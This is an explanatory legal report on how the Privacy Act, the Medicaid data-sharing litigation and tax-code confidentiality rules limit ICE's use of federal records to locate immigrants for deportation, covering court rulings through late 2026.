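Large government files usually mix people the Act covers with people it does not, and the agency often cannot tell which are which. Officials call these files mixed systems. *Managing “Mixed Systems” of Records Under the Privacy Act of 1974* (2026), a short history from the Association of Public Data Users, explains that willfully keeping a system of records on covered people without a public notice is a crime. An agency that published no notice because all its records concerned foreigners would be in violation as soon as one of those foreigners got a green card.

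This difficulty gives immigrants some indirect protection. If HHS cannot reliably separate citizens from other Medicaid enrollees, it cannot send ICE the unprotected records without sending protected ones as well. If HHS could identify the unprotected people accurately, the Privacy Act would no longer block sending their records, and any objection would have to rest on another law.

In 1975, the White House's Office of Management and Budget encouraged agencies to treat mixed systems as fully covered by the Privacy Act, according to a letter from the ACLU (2017). DHS adopted that approach across the department in 2007. Everyone in a mixed system could then ask to see and correct their records, although noncitizens without green cards still could not sue.

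In January 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to exclude people other than citizens and green-card holders from Privacy Act protections, as far as the law allowed. DHS dropped its 2007 policy and promised to apply general privacy principles to everyone, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS rescinds application of Privacy Act protections to non-LPR immigrants*. President Biden revoked the order in 2021.

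DHS then restored the older approach in its *Privacy Policy Regarding Collection, Use, Retention, and Dissemination of Personally Identifiable Information* (2022). Under this instruction, DHS applies the Act's limits on disclosure, its requirements that records be accurate and relevant, and its access and correction rights to everyone in a mixed system. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which removed the reason DHS had given for the instruction but did not cancel it. APDU's history, published in March 2026, lists no later change.

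The instruction offers weak protection. DHS wrote that it creates no right to go to court and that the department may withdraw it "at any time". It also leaves ICE's exemptions in place, so a person without a green card gets no more access to an exempt file than a citizen does.

### Is ELITE a "matching program"?

Some critics think a stricter part of the Act applies. In 1988 Congress added rules for computer matching, in which agencies compare databases to find people who appear in both. Before a match, the agencies must sign a written agreement covering its purpose, its legal authority, the records involved and what they know about the records' accuracy. They must send Congress a copy thirty days before the agreement takes effect, and it can last no more than eighteen months unless renewed. An agency generally may not act against anyone based on a match until it has independently checked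 the result, notified the person and, in most cases, allowed thirty days for a reply.

Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues suggest that these rules may cover ELITE because it combines data from several agencies to produce an address score. They found no public sign of a matching agreement or notice to the people targeted. They concede that the public record is not enough to show whether ELITE is a covered matching program.

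The main obstacle is the definition, which depends on the purpose of the comparison. A computer comparison of records counts as a matching program only if its purpose is to:

- check whether people qualify for a federal benefit or comply with its rules;
- recover payments or debts under a federal benefit programme;
- compare federal personnel or payroll records.

As ICE and Palantir describe it, ELITE does none of these things. It compares records to find people ICE may want to arrest. Evidence that ICE also used it to check benefit claims would change this conclusion, but more information about its data sources or accuracy would not.

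The critics could point to another part of the definition, which excludes some matches by agencies that mainly enforce criminal law, when they are gathering evidence against a named person in an existing investigation. They could argue that Congress would not have needed this exclusion unless law enforcement matches were otherwise covered. ELITE's map would have trouble meeting the exclusion's conditions, because ERO's work is mostly civil and a map search may begin with no particular person in mind.

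But the exclusion makes sense without that conclusion. Criminal investigators sometimes compare benefit records to catch fraud, and the rules would cover such a match if Congress had not excluded it. The required notice also suits a benefits office better than an arrest team, because an office can write to someone and wait thirty days before stopping a payment, while a notice from ICE would warn people of their arrest. Under the wording of the statute, ELITE is probably not a matching program.

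The matching rules could still apply to an earlier step. If HHS and DHS compared Medicaid records to check whether enrollees met the programme's immigration rules, that would be a benefits match. The agencies' matching agreement would have to ban copying or passing on the records unless another law required it or the match depended on it. Moving addresses from those records into ELITE could then break the agreement, even though ELITE is not a matching program.

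Congress also wrote in 1988 that nothing in the matching law authorises "a national data bank" that merges different agencies' files on individuals. An agency would need other legal authority to create one, though the provision does not ban it outright.

### The order on "information silos"

On March 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos". It directed agency heads to give designated officials full access to unclassified records and to allow sharing and consolidation of those records within and between agencies. They were also to withdraw guidance that hindered this and review their system of records notices. American Community Media's *‘Hungry for Data’* treats the order as part of an effort to dismantle privacy protections.

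An executive order cannot repeal or suspend an act of Congress, and this one directs agencies to act only as far as is "consistent with law". HHS therefore still needs consent or an exception before it discloses a covered record to ICE. The order also cannot change the purpose for which HHS collected an address years earlier, and the test for a routine use depends on that purpose.

An executive order can still loosen the limits in practice. Agencies can add routine uses, drop voluntary policies and start granting requests that the Act lets them refuse. The Act also defines relevance by purposes set "by statute or by executive order", so a president can expand what an agency has reason to keep. An order could revoke DHS's 2022 policy on mixed systems, because no statute requires it.

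The government has a stronger argument when it can cite another statute, because Congress can make exceptions to the Privacy Act. The dispute is then over how much the other statute covers. For example, 8 U.S.C. 1360(b), which is central to the litigation over Medicaid records, directs federal agencies to give immigration authorities information on the identity and location of noncitizens when asked.

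### What a person can win

The Act allows lawsuits, but its remedies are narrow. A court can order an agency to correct a person's record or let them see it. For most other violations, including unlawful disclosure, the person can recover only money and must prove that the agency acted intentionally or willfully. The minimum award is $1,000 plus legal costs.

The Supreme Court has made it hard to win damages under the Privacy Act. In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), the Labor Department had put a coal miner's Social Security number on notices sent to other people. The Court held that he could not collect the $1,000 minimum without first proving actual damages. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), investigators had compared Social Security records with those of about 45,000 pilots, which exposed one pilot's HIV status. The Court held that actual damages mean financial loss and do not include humiliation or distress.

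If officers relying on a bad record held a naturalized citizen for an afternoon and she missed a $150 shift, she would receive $1,000 if she could prove a willful violation and the lost pay. If they held her on her day off, she would receive nothing, even if she was just as frightened. She would also have to overcome ICE's claim that its files are exempt from lawsuits. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *Tijerina v. Walters* (1987) that agencies cannot use such an exemption to block suits over duties from which they cannot exempt themselves. That ruling would preserve a claim for unlawful disclosure but probably not one for inaccuracy.

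Because the Act provides for court orders only to let people see or correct their records, courts have generally refused to issue injunctions under it against other violations. The Supreme Court suggested in a footnote to *Doe v. Chao* that the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) might allow such injunctions. Plaintiffs under the APA can get an unlawful policy set aside without proving financial loss. Organisations can also sue on behalf of their members, which would matter in a dispute over ELITE because few people could know they were on its map.

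In May 2025 DHS connected the SAVE system to Social Security records and allowed states to check voters in bulk, but it did not publish the required notice until the end of October. The League of Women Voters and EPIC sued, and Judge Sooknanan at first refused to pause the changes because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. States then used the system, and some of the League's members lost their voter registrations after SAVE wrongly identified them as noncitizens. In June 2026 the judge held that the overhaul violated the Privacy Act, the Social Security Act and the APA, and set it aside.

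The government and Texas, which had joined the case on its side, raised objections that would also arise in a challenge to ELITE. DHS (2026) argued that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue and that another statute, 8 U.S.C. 1373, authorised the system. In *Texas Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2026), the state argued that the plaintiffs had identified no discrete, final agency action for a court to review. It also argued that the complaint about the missing notice was moot because the agencies had since published notices and taken comments, citing a January 2026 ruling by another judge of the same court. If the mootness argument is right, ICE could end a lawsuit over a missing notice by publishing one, though it could not cure an unlawful disclosure that way.

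In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the ruling. The majority's main reason was that the government had raised its central Social Security Act arguments only after losing in the lower court. Three weeks later, the Supreme Court granted the pause in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). The vote was 6–3, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. DHS may keep using the expanded system for now, but the Court's order does not finally decide whether the overhaul broke the Privacy Act.

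## What have courts decided about ICE's use of Medicaid records?

ICE may use some Medicaid records to find people for deportation, at least while the main lawsuit over those records continues. In December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, held that the law entitles ICE to basic details, such as an address and date of birth, about people living in the country unlawfully. For the 22 states that had sued, he barred ICE from obtaining anything more, including any record about a citizen or green-card holder. Health officials broke that order three times in the next six months, and ICE gave Palantir a file that the order had barred the agency from obtaining. Nothing made public shows that the file reached ELITE.

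### How the records reached ICE

States run Medicaid with federal help. Every month they must report on their enrollees to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the part of HHS that oversees the programme. The reports go into a database called T-MSIS. According to the Minnesota Department of Human Services (2026), the reports include each person's name, address, date of birth, Social Security or Medicaid number, and immigration status.

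People without legal status generally cannot enrol in Medicaid, but some appear in its records. The programme may pay for emergency care, such as childbirth, when a patient's immigration status rules out ordinary cover, according to CHLPI (2026), a health-law centre at Harvard Law School. Some lawful immigrants also qualify only for emergency care, which is one reason the version of the records that researchers use is hard to sort by legal status, according to KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement*.

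Since at least 2013, ICE had followed a published policy of not using Medicaid information for immigration enforcement. CMS told patients that it used their details only to run its health programmes. On June 10, 2025, HHS told CMS officials to transfer enrollees' data to DHS, according to a timeline by the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. The files DHS received that month held millions of people's records.

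HHS defended the transfer as a way to reserve Medicaid for people entitled to it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump HHS Blocked From Providing Medicaid Data to ICE* (2025). DHS gave broader reasons, including finding violent criminals, removing noncitizens from voter rolls and learning which benefits they used. The Privacy Act's matching rules cover benefits checks like the one HHS described, but Judge Chhabria did not discuss those rules in either of his main orders.

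Twenty states sued on July 1. They alleged violations of the APA, the Privacy Act, medical-privacy law and the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. Eight days later, CMS and ICE signed a formal agreement that gave ICE direct access to T-MSIS and a second CMS database, which together held the records of more than 78 million people.

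The public did not see the agreement for months. The Freedom of the Press Foundation and 404 Media sued DHS for a copy, and a government lawyer then pointed out that it had already been disclosed in the states' case, according to 404 Media's *Here is the Agreement Giving ICE Medicaid Patients' Data*.

### The August 2025 injunction

Chhabria first ruled on August 12, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). He wrote that nothing seemed "categorically unlawful" about DHS getting data from HHS for immigration enforcement, and that several statutes appeared to allow or even require it.

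The states won on procedural grounds. Under the APA, an agency may change its policy but must explain the change, and must explain it more fully when people have relied on the old policy. Patients had enrolled in Medicaid, and states and clinics had encouraged them to, on the understanding that ICE would not see their details. Chhabria found no sign that HHS or DHS had considered how ending that promise would affect Medicaid, or had considered a narrower arrangement, such as giving ICE only the addresses of people in the country illegally. CMS instead appeared to have given ICE "unfettered access to all information about all Medicaid patients", including citizens.

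To get an injunction, the states also had to show irreparable harm. State Medicaid officials and health-care providers described immigrants leaving the programme, avoiding emergency and preventive care, and running up hospital bills that nobody would pay. Chhabria accepted this evidence. He called the government's interest in enforcement legitimate but thought it could wait while the agencies did the work they had skipped.

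He therefore barred HHS from sharing the suing states' Medicaid data with DHS for immigration enforcement, and barred DHS from using the data it already had. The ban would end 14 days after both agencies made a reasoned decision. He refused to make them publish a proposed rule and take public comments first. He was sceptical of the states' argument under the Constitution's Spending Clause, which governs conditions on federal money.

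The order covered only the suing states because they had asked for nothing broader. Chhabria wrote in a footnote that they could presumably have asked him to temporarily set aside the whole policy. Kentucky and Wisconsin joined the suit in late August, and in September he extended the injunction to them over the government's objection, bringing the total to 22 states.

### Why the December order let ICE have addresses

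In November, ICE and CMS each issued a document explaining the new policy, and the states asked for another injunction. Chhabria ruled on December 29, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's second *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). He allowed ICE to have basic biographical, location and contact information on people unlawfully present, but blocked the rest of the policy.

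The government relied mainly on 8 U.S.C. 1360(b), an immigration statute under which information in any department's records "as to the identity and location of aliens" in the country "shall be made available" to the immigration authorities on request. It also relied on 6 U.S.C. 122, part of the law that created DHS. That section gives the DHS secretary access to other agencies' information on matters within the secretary's responsibility, "as the President may further provide".

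Section 1360(b) is worded very broadly, applying to any information in any records kept by any department. It plainly covers an address but less plainly covers a phone number or immigration status, and Chhabria did not match each item to a statute. Section 122 could cover any items that section 1360(b) does not, but only if the president has provided for the access. Chhabria's order does not identify a presidential direction, though President Trump's March 2025 order on information silos is the obvious candidate.

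The states replied that the two statutes let DHS request the data but did not authorise CMS to hand it over. Chhabria thought this reading made no sense given the word "shall". He reasoned that DHS's entitlement to information would mean nothing unless the agency holding it had a duty to provide it.

The states next pointed to four laws that restrict what HHS may disclose:

- **The Affordable Care Act.** Its regulations protect data that the health insurance exchanges collect or create. ICE had asked for Medicaid data, which comes from elsewhere.
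- **The Privacy Act.** Its exception for law enforcement permits disclosure, and Chhabria put the records of the people it protects off limits anyway.
- **HIPAA**, the 1996 law on the privacy of medical records. Its regulations also permit disclosures for law enforcement.
- **The Social Security Act.** It forbids disclosure of these files except as the agency's regulations prescribe "and except as otherwise provided by Federal law". Section 1360(b) is such a federal law.

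The Social Security Act point was the closest of the four. The states argued that "and" meant both conditions had to hold, so CMS needed its own regulation as well as another statute. Chhabria answered that CMS could then defeat a command from Congress by never writing the regulation. His reading also fits ordinary usage, since a sign reading "no parking except on Sundays and except on public holidays" lets people park on any Sunday, not only on Sundays that are also holidays.

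Chhabria dealt with the Privacy Act and HIPAA more briefly. The order does not examine whether ICE's request was specific enough for the Privacy Act exception, but this does not affect the result because the people the Act covers were already excluded. HIPAA's regulations also set conditions on disclosures to law enforcement. One provision allows disclosures that another law requires, which fits his reading of section 1360(b).

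The states also repeated the argument that had won in August, that the agencies had ignored people's reliance on the old promise. This time ICE had addressed that reliance in its memo. It gave "little to no weight" to the reliance of people in the country unlawfully, reasoning that the law already requires them to give DHS much of this information. It also gave the states' interests little weight, saying they merely reflected the system Congress had set up.

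Chhabria called the two documents "hardly masterpieces" but accepted them, because the APA requires an agency to consider reliance and lets the agency decide how much weight to give it. The evidence of harm to Medicaid that had persuaded him in August was no weaker in December, but the agencies had now explained why they were going ahead. States that disagree with the trade-off would have to raise their objection with Congress.

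The last objection was that CMS had made a new rule without public notice and comment. Chhabria rejected it for much the same reason. If the statutes already required CMS to share the data, its notice did not change anyone's legal duties and only described how CMS would carry out its own.

### What ICE may and may not receive

For the 22 states, HHS may give ICE information only if it comes from Medicaid, concerns only people "not lawfully residing in the United States", and consists of:

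- citizenship status;
- immigration status;
- address;
- phone number;
- date of birth;
- Medicaid ID number.

The list of details HHS may share does not include names, presumably because ICE supplies them when it asks. HHS may not share health records or any data about citizens and green-card holders. If it cannot separate the permitted details from the forbidden ones, it may not send any of them. That condition is hard to meet because Medicaid files mix lawful and unlawful residents.

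Chhabria blocked the rest of the policy because he could not tell what it covered. The documents did not make clear whether ICE could request data for purposes beyond criminal immigration investigations and civil enforcement, or whether it could get records on citizens or green-card holders, such as the relatives of someone it wanted to deport. They allowed some requests "case-by-case" without giving the criteria. The policy might also have covered medical information, though Chhabria found it hard to imagine why ICE would need it.

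At a hearing on December 9, the government's lawyers told the judge that the policy covered only people who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. They later conceded in a brief that the ICE memo "does not preclude the possibility" of obtaining information about citizens. The judge found the policy likely arbitrary and capricious because the government could not describe it consistently. The injunction will last until the case ends, or until 14 days after the agencies issue a new policy explaining what additional information ICE needs and why.

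The court set no limits on the Medicaid information ICE can get in the 28 states that did not sue, according to the Bangor Daily News (2026). One sentence of the order could be read as covering every state, because it restricts ICE's use of "any data obtained from HHS or CMS" without mentioning the suing states. But the states had sought protection for their own data, so the newspaper's reading is more natural. The statutes still apply in those 28 states, so a citizen in Texas keeps her rights under the Privacy Act, though no court order keeps her Medicaid file from ICE.

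### The January files

The August injunction stayed in place until January 5, 2026. Two days later CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some in the country legally. CMS had first checked ICE's request against Medicaid records and removed the people recorded as citizens, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026) that drew on court filings. CMS evidently filtered only by citizenship, although the order also required it to leave out lawful residents.

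On January 9 ICE asked for the records of 5,948 refugees living in Minnesota, and CMS sent a spreadsheet on January 19. CMS later found that its records listed about 50 of them as US citizens or nationals. Nearly all the others had presumably been admitted lawfully too, because the government screens and approves refugees before they arrive. The senators asked DHS whether it now considers a refugee to be "not lawfully residing" in the country.

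The states did not know any of this at first. They had asked the government to confirm that HHS would not share the records of certain groups, including visa holders, refugees, asylum applicants and people with temporary protections. According to the California Attorney General's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), the government's lawyers replied on February 6 that a visa or green card was "not completely determinative", because even a green-card holder can lose the right to stay after committing a crime. The states argued that such a person remains lawfully present until a final decision to the contrary. Theirs is the better reading of the order, which put green-card holders' records off limits with no exception for those who might later become deportable.

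On February 20 the government wrote that ICE was still working out the "edge cases" in a "large and complex data set". It said ICE had not loaded the data into any system that officers use, and had not used it in any operation. On March 13 it repeated that the data was outside ICE's enforcement databases, and proposed to load only the records of people with final removal orders that no court had put on hold.

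The government's filter would have let through the records of some people on the states' protected list unless ICE also checked for "withholding of removal", which stops the government from sending someone to a country where they would face persecution. When an immigration judge grants this protection, the judge also issues a removal order, so the person has a final order even though they may live and work in the United States for years.

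The states asked Chhabria on March 26 to enforce his order. Shortly before they filed, the government promised that ICE would delete the data it had received since December. On April 9 the government conceded in court that CMS "should not have shared" the January 7 file and that both transfers went beyond what the court had allowed. It also disclosed that ICE had begun converting the January 7 file into a format its enforcement systems could use. This may be consistent with the assurance that nothing had been loaded, since conversion comes before loading, but it shows that ICE intended to do more than store the data.

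### Did the government stop in April or did the judge stop it in May?

At a hearing on April 30, the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' Medicaid data for immigration enforcement until Judge Chhabria clarified his injunction, according to Law360's running coverage of *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. He did not rule that day but asked for more briefs, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Improper Sharing of Medicaid Data with ICE*. He warned the government's lawyers that if the government could not be "sufficiently careful", it could not use the information.

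In late May, Judge Chhabria temporarily halted the sharing of data between CMS and ICE for immigration enforcement, NPR reported. His order covered new transfers, whereas in April the government had promised to pause its use of data it already had.

### The second transfer, the leftover copies and Palantir

On June 9, about two weeks after Chhabria's pause, CMS sent ICE the January 7 file again. The government told the court in early July that CMS had sent it by accident while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. Alberto Briseno, a section chief in HSI, ICE's investigative branch, stated in a declaration that ICE staff deleted the file once they discovered it and had not used it for law enforcement.

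A day later, ICE searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had copies of the January 7 dataset, more than three months after the government had promised to delete it. Briseno wrote that he knew of no others, but that the searches had "highlighted technological difficulties" in promising that ICE had found every version. The earlier assurances about deletion therefore rested on less checking than the states had reason to expect.

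The states revealed in their next filing, on July 16, that ICE had given the data to Palantir. Their lawyers had asked what federal officials had done to make sure that Palantir and other contractors no longer had it. The government replied that ICE had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and that the data had since been deleted from the chat. It also produced a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete the file.

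Removing a file from a chat does not remove the copies that people have already downloaded. The public evidence that those copies were deleted comes from Palantir, which told NPR that the dataset "was purged pursuant to government instruction". The company also said that customers control their own data, and that its employees get access only to help integrate and analyse it, not to store it or use it for the company's purposes. There is no reason to think the statement is false, but Palantir did not say how many employees had received the file, when they deleted it or whether anyone outside the company had checked.

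Sending the file by chat also weakens the audit log as a safeguard, because people can share a spreadsheet attached to a Teams message without using Palantir's platform.

The states argued that an agency unable to find the Medicaid records it already holds should not get more. The government wanted Chhabria to widen his order so that ICE could receive data on potentially all immigrants without permanent status, including those with temporary permission to stay. On August 17, Senator Edward Markey and four colleagues demanded that DHS stop taking any Medicaid data until a full review. They asked whether anyone had been disciplined and whether ICE had arrested or investigated anyone named in the files.

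### Visa holders, DACA and temporary protected status

The December order protects people who are "lawfully residing" in the country, and the two sides disagreed about whom that includes. ICE's original request excluded only permanent residents and people "permanently residing" with the government's knowledge, so it would have covered a nurse on a three-year work visa.

On September 3 Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid, unexpired visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was not persuaded that it mattered whether they were in the country permanently. "I don't understand the magic of permanently in that context," he said, adding that these people "are here lawfully".

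The judge did not settle whether ICE can have the records of two other large groups. Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) shields from deportation some people whose parents brought them to the country as children. Temporary protected status lets people stay while war or disaster makes their home country unsafe. Becker's describes the judge as sceptical about letting ICE have either group's records. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he was unsure how the injunction should apply to DACA. He evidently leaned towards the states but did not rule for them, and he told the two sides to agree on the injunction's scope.

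DACA is the harder of the two. The government has always described it as a temporary decision not to deport someone, not as a legal immigration status. Its lawyers could argue that a person can have permission to remain in the US without "lawfully residing" there. The states' best reply is that the order's test is residence, and that people who live in the country with the government's express permission are lawfully residing there in any ordinary sense.

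No agreement, further order or appeal appears to have been reported since the hearing. The December injunction and the September ruling on visas therefore seem to still be in force, though it is unclear whether Chhabria has lifted the pause he ordered in May. On September 9, House members wrote to HHS to demand an end to the sharing, alleging that CMS was still going beyond the court's limits, according to the Office of Representative Yvette Clarke (2026). The latest breach the government is known to have admitted was on June 9.

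In September a federal judge in New York refused to block a separate HHS plan to share aid recipients' information with DHS and other agencies. The nonprofits that sued had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*. The states in the Medicaid case were better placed to show irreparable harm because they run the programme and could document how the sharing affected it.

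Congress ended Medicaid eligibility for refugees, asylees and many other lawful immigrants effective October 1, 2026, and CHLPI expects them to lose their coverage. Their absence from future Medicaid files may slowly make the files easier to sort, but the change does not help people already in them. In February, Minnesota's health officials warned enrollees that leaving Medicaid would not erase the data CMS had already received.

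### Does the case show Medicaid data inside ELITE?

The evidence shows that ICE wanted the data for its enforcement systems and that Palantir had one of the files. In the March 13 message, the government called loading the filtered records "the next step". Palantir explained that its staff handle customers' data to integrate it, which also fits a plan to load the file into one of its systems at ICE, though that system could have been ICM or ImmigrationOS rather than ELITE.

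The government denied in February and again in March that the data had gone into any enforcement database. Nothing in the public filings contradicts this, and Briseno's later declaration that ICE made no law enforcement use of the second copy supports it. Some accounts go beyond the evidence. For instance, the Association of Health Care Journalists (2026) refers reporters to EFF's early item about a Palantir tool that "feeds on Medicaid data".

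The government's denials in its February and March messages concerned only data that CMS sent after the December order. As the states pointed out in their March motion, the messages do not account for the files DHS received in June 2025, or for anything ICE took from the databases between the July agreement and the August injunction. ELITE was already running between the agreement and the injunction, and by January 2026 its user guide listed HHS as a source of addresses. Chhabria's August order forbade ICE to keep using the suing states' data, but there is no public account of whether ICE removed any from its systems.

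Data from the other 28 states is another possible source. The court never stopped ICE from using it, and CMS was preparing to share more of it when it sent the wrong file in June. If Medicaid addresses appear in ELITE, that data is probably the simplest explanation.

The messages also bear on whether ICE uses outside records to find new people or only to update addresses. The government wrote that ICE based its requests on its own data about "removal cases it is pursuing", which suggests updating. Even the January file is consistent with this, because ICE has several million open cases and a request covering most of them would produce a file on millions of people. The Minnesota request is harder to explain as updating because it singled out refugees, and ICE would have had no evident ground to remove most of them.

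The National Health Law Program (2026), an advocacy group, sued DHS and CMS in April 2026 for records that would show how much Medicaid data ICE has received. Even if those records showed Medicaid addresses on officers' maps, they would not by themselves prove a violation of Chhabria's order, because ICE may lawfully use some of those addresses, such as that of a person in California who has a final removal order and no protection from deportation. To identify a violation, the states would have to know whose address it was, which state had reported it and when ICE received it.

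## May ICE use tax, Social Security and other federal records?

ICE may get home addresses from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) only to investigate particular people for crimes, not simply to find people to deport. In August 2025 the IRS gave ICE 47,289 addresses through a procedure that a federal appeals court has since found likely unlawful, and a judge in Massachusetts has barred ICE from using the addresses. Congress protects Social Security records less strictly, and courts have said little about ICE's use of them. No public evidence shows that ELITE's map includes either kind of record.

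### The strictest privacy law

Everyone who earns income in the United States owes tax on it, whatever their immigration status. The IRS issues taxpayer numbers to people who cannot get a Social Security number so that they can file returns. For decades it told them that immigration officers would not see their files.

In 1976, after the Watergate scandal exposed White House attempts to use tax files against political enemies, Congress rewrote section 6103 of the tax code. The section now makes tax returns and nearly everything the IRS learns from them, including the taxpayer's address, confidential. Federal employees may disclose them only where the tax code itself allows it, as Judge Indira Talwani explained in *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent* (2026). The same limit applies to employees of any other agency that receives them.

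The tax code's confidentiality rule has several exceptions for investigations of non-tax crimes. To get information a taxpayer put on a return, investigators normally need a court order, and the judge must find reasonable cause to believe that someone committed a specific crime. To use tax records to find a fugitive, they need a court order and a federal felony arrest warrant.

ICE relied on an exception that does not involve a judge, section 6103(i)(2). It covers information the IRS got from somewhere other than the taxpayer, such as papers that police seized in a raid. The head of an agency or another listed senior official must ask in writing and supply:

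- the taxpayer's name and address;
- the tax years concerned;
- the law under which the agency is investigating;
- the specific reasons why the information may be relevant.

Only staff who are "personally and directly engaged" in the criminal case may receive the information, and they may use it only for that case. Deportation is a civil matter, so an officer who only wants to find and deport someone does not qualify.

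### Can ICE ask for nothing but an address?

Because taxpayers supply their own addresses, an agency would ordinarily need a court order to obtain them. But section 6103(i)(2) provides that a taxpayer's identity, which includes the mailing address, "shall not be treated as taxpayer return information" for its purposes. The dispute is over whether this sentence lets an agency request an address alone.

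Until April 2025, the IRS manual told staff to refuse requests for only an address, because the requester has to provide an address in the first place. The law's history offered support for this reading. In 1982 the White House counsel, Fred Fielding, explained that Congress had added the sentence because the IRS could not send an investigator a file without saying whose it was, and the name and address usually came from the taxpayer's own return. On this account, the address served only to identify the other information.

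The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this view in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (February 2026). Judge Harry Edwards wrote for the court that the text was "crystal clear". An address is not taxpayer return information under this exception, so the IRS must disclose it in response to a valid request. The court saw nothing absurd in requiring an agency to supply an address to get one, since the agency might want to update an old address or confirm the one it has.

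The court was probably right about the text, but it gave the legislative history less weight than it deserved. A 1982 conference report said Congress intended to protect identity information unless the agency was also asking for other information. The government's best counter-example was a 1981 report from the Senate Armed Services Committee, a committee that had not written the tax law. Even so, courts generally do not let a committee's report override a statute's plain words.

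### The agreement and the 47,289 addresses

On February 18, 2025, ICE asked the IRS to help it find about 700,000 people with final removal orders. By Talwani's account, ICE wanted the information to locate people, which section 6103(i)(2) does not allow as a purpose in itself.

The two agencies signed an agreement on April 7 that described the work as criminal investigation. The agreement relied mainly on 8 U.S.C. 1253(a)(1), which makes it a crime to willfully stay in the country for more than 90 days after a final removal order. DHS asserted in the agreement that it was criminally investigating each of these people. The government has a reasonable legal basis for this, because many people who stay after a final order may well have committed the crime. But the agreement also cited the president's instruction to identify and remove people in the country illegally.

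On paper, the agreement followed the statute closely. ICE promised to supply each person's name and address, the date of the removal order and the names of the officers working on the case. The IRS promised to return any incomplete request.

The IRS did not keep that promise. In July it began processing requests covering as many as 1.28 million people, according to *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026). Its computers checked the address field only for a five- or nine-digit number, the length of a US postal code. So a request with a name, a taxpayer number and "00000" for the address could pass, and the IRS would send back the person's home address.

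On August 7 the IRS gave ICE 47,289 records, about one for every 27 people on the list. ICE had named the same employee as the contact on every request, according to *D.C. Circuit Sides with CHC and 115 Members of Congress* (2026), a statement by the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, which had filed a brief against the IRS. Spending one minute on each of the 1.28 million cases would have taken that employee more than ten years of full-time work. It is hard to see how one person could have been "personally and directly engaged" in all of them.

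### Why the rulings seem to conflict

Three lawsuits have tested the arrangement. The outcomes look inconsistent, partly because the plaintiffs challenged different things.

| Case | Trial court | Appeal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* | Washington, D.C., May 12, 2025: refused to block the agreement | D.C. Circuit, February 24, 2026: agreed | No injunction |
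| *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS* | Washington, D.C., November 21, 2025: blocked the IRS's procedure | D.C. Circuit, September 8, 2026: agreed | IRS may share only in strict compliance with section 6103(i)(2) |
| *Community Economic Development Center v. Bessent* | Massachusetts, February 5, 2026: barred ICE and DHS from using the data | First Circuit: heard argument by early October 2026 | Injunction stands; no appeal decision reported |

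The *Centro* plaintiffs, a group of immigrant organisations, sued before the IRS had shared anything, so the court could judge only the written agreement. It held that agreeing to share addresses in response to valid requests was probably lawful, and that the agreement was a nonbinding policy statement, which plaintiffs cannot challenge under the APA.

Attorney General Pam Bondi welcomed the ruling as a "crucial victory" that allowed the Treasury to share IRS data with ICE, according to the Washington Examiner (2026). The ruling did allow some sharing, but the court expressly declined to rule on anything the agencies had done since signing the agreement, and the November order against the IRS stayed in place.

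The government had told the judges in *Centro* that the IRS would not answer a request without a name and address. On February 11, less than two weeks before the decision, it admitted that the IRS had answered without them. Edwards wrote that the court expected the IRS to act as the government had described from then on.

The second case, *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), concerned what the IRS had actually done. The plaintiffs were a nonprofit that advises low-income taxpayers, a small-business association and two unions. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the August 7 disclosure was unlawful. She barred the IRS from giving DHS any tax information under section 6103(i)(2) unless it strictly complies with that section. The IRS must also give advance notice of any disclosure, and may file the notice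 under seal.

On appeal, the government argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury that would let them sue and, citing *Centro*, that there was no final policy to review. Judge Patricia Millett, who had joined the *Centro* opinion, did not accept the second argument. An IRS official had described how the procedure worked in a sworn declaration, which Millett called the "rubber meets the road document", according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*.

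The appeals court ruled unanimously for the plaintiffs. Law&Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that the procedure checked for "any random five or nine digits". The procedure also let ICE obtain records without naming the investigator responsible or explaining why the information was relevant, according to Public Citizen, the advocacy group that brought *Centro*. Judge Cornelia Pillard called the government's complaint that the injunction hampered criminal investigations "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

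The two decisions are consistent. ICE can lawfully get an address from the IRS if it makes a proper request about a particular person, but the IRS had built a system that did not check whether requests were proper. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* also distinguishes the agreement from the procedure.

### Was the error rate 5 percent or 90 percent?

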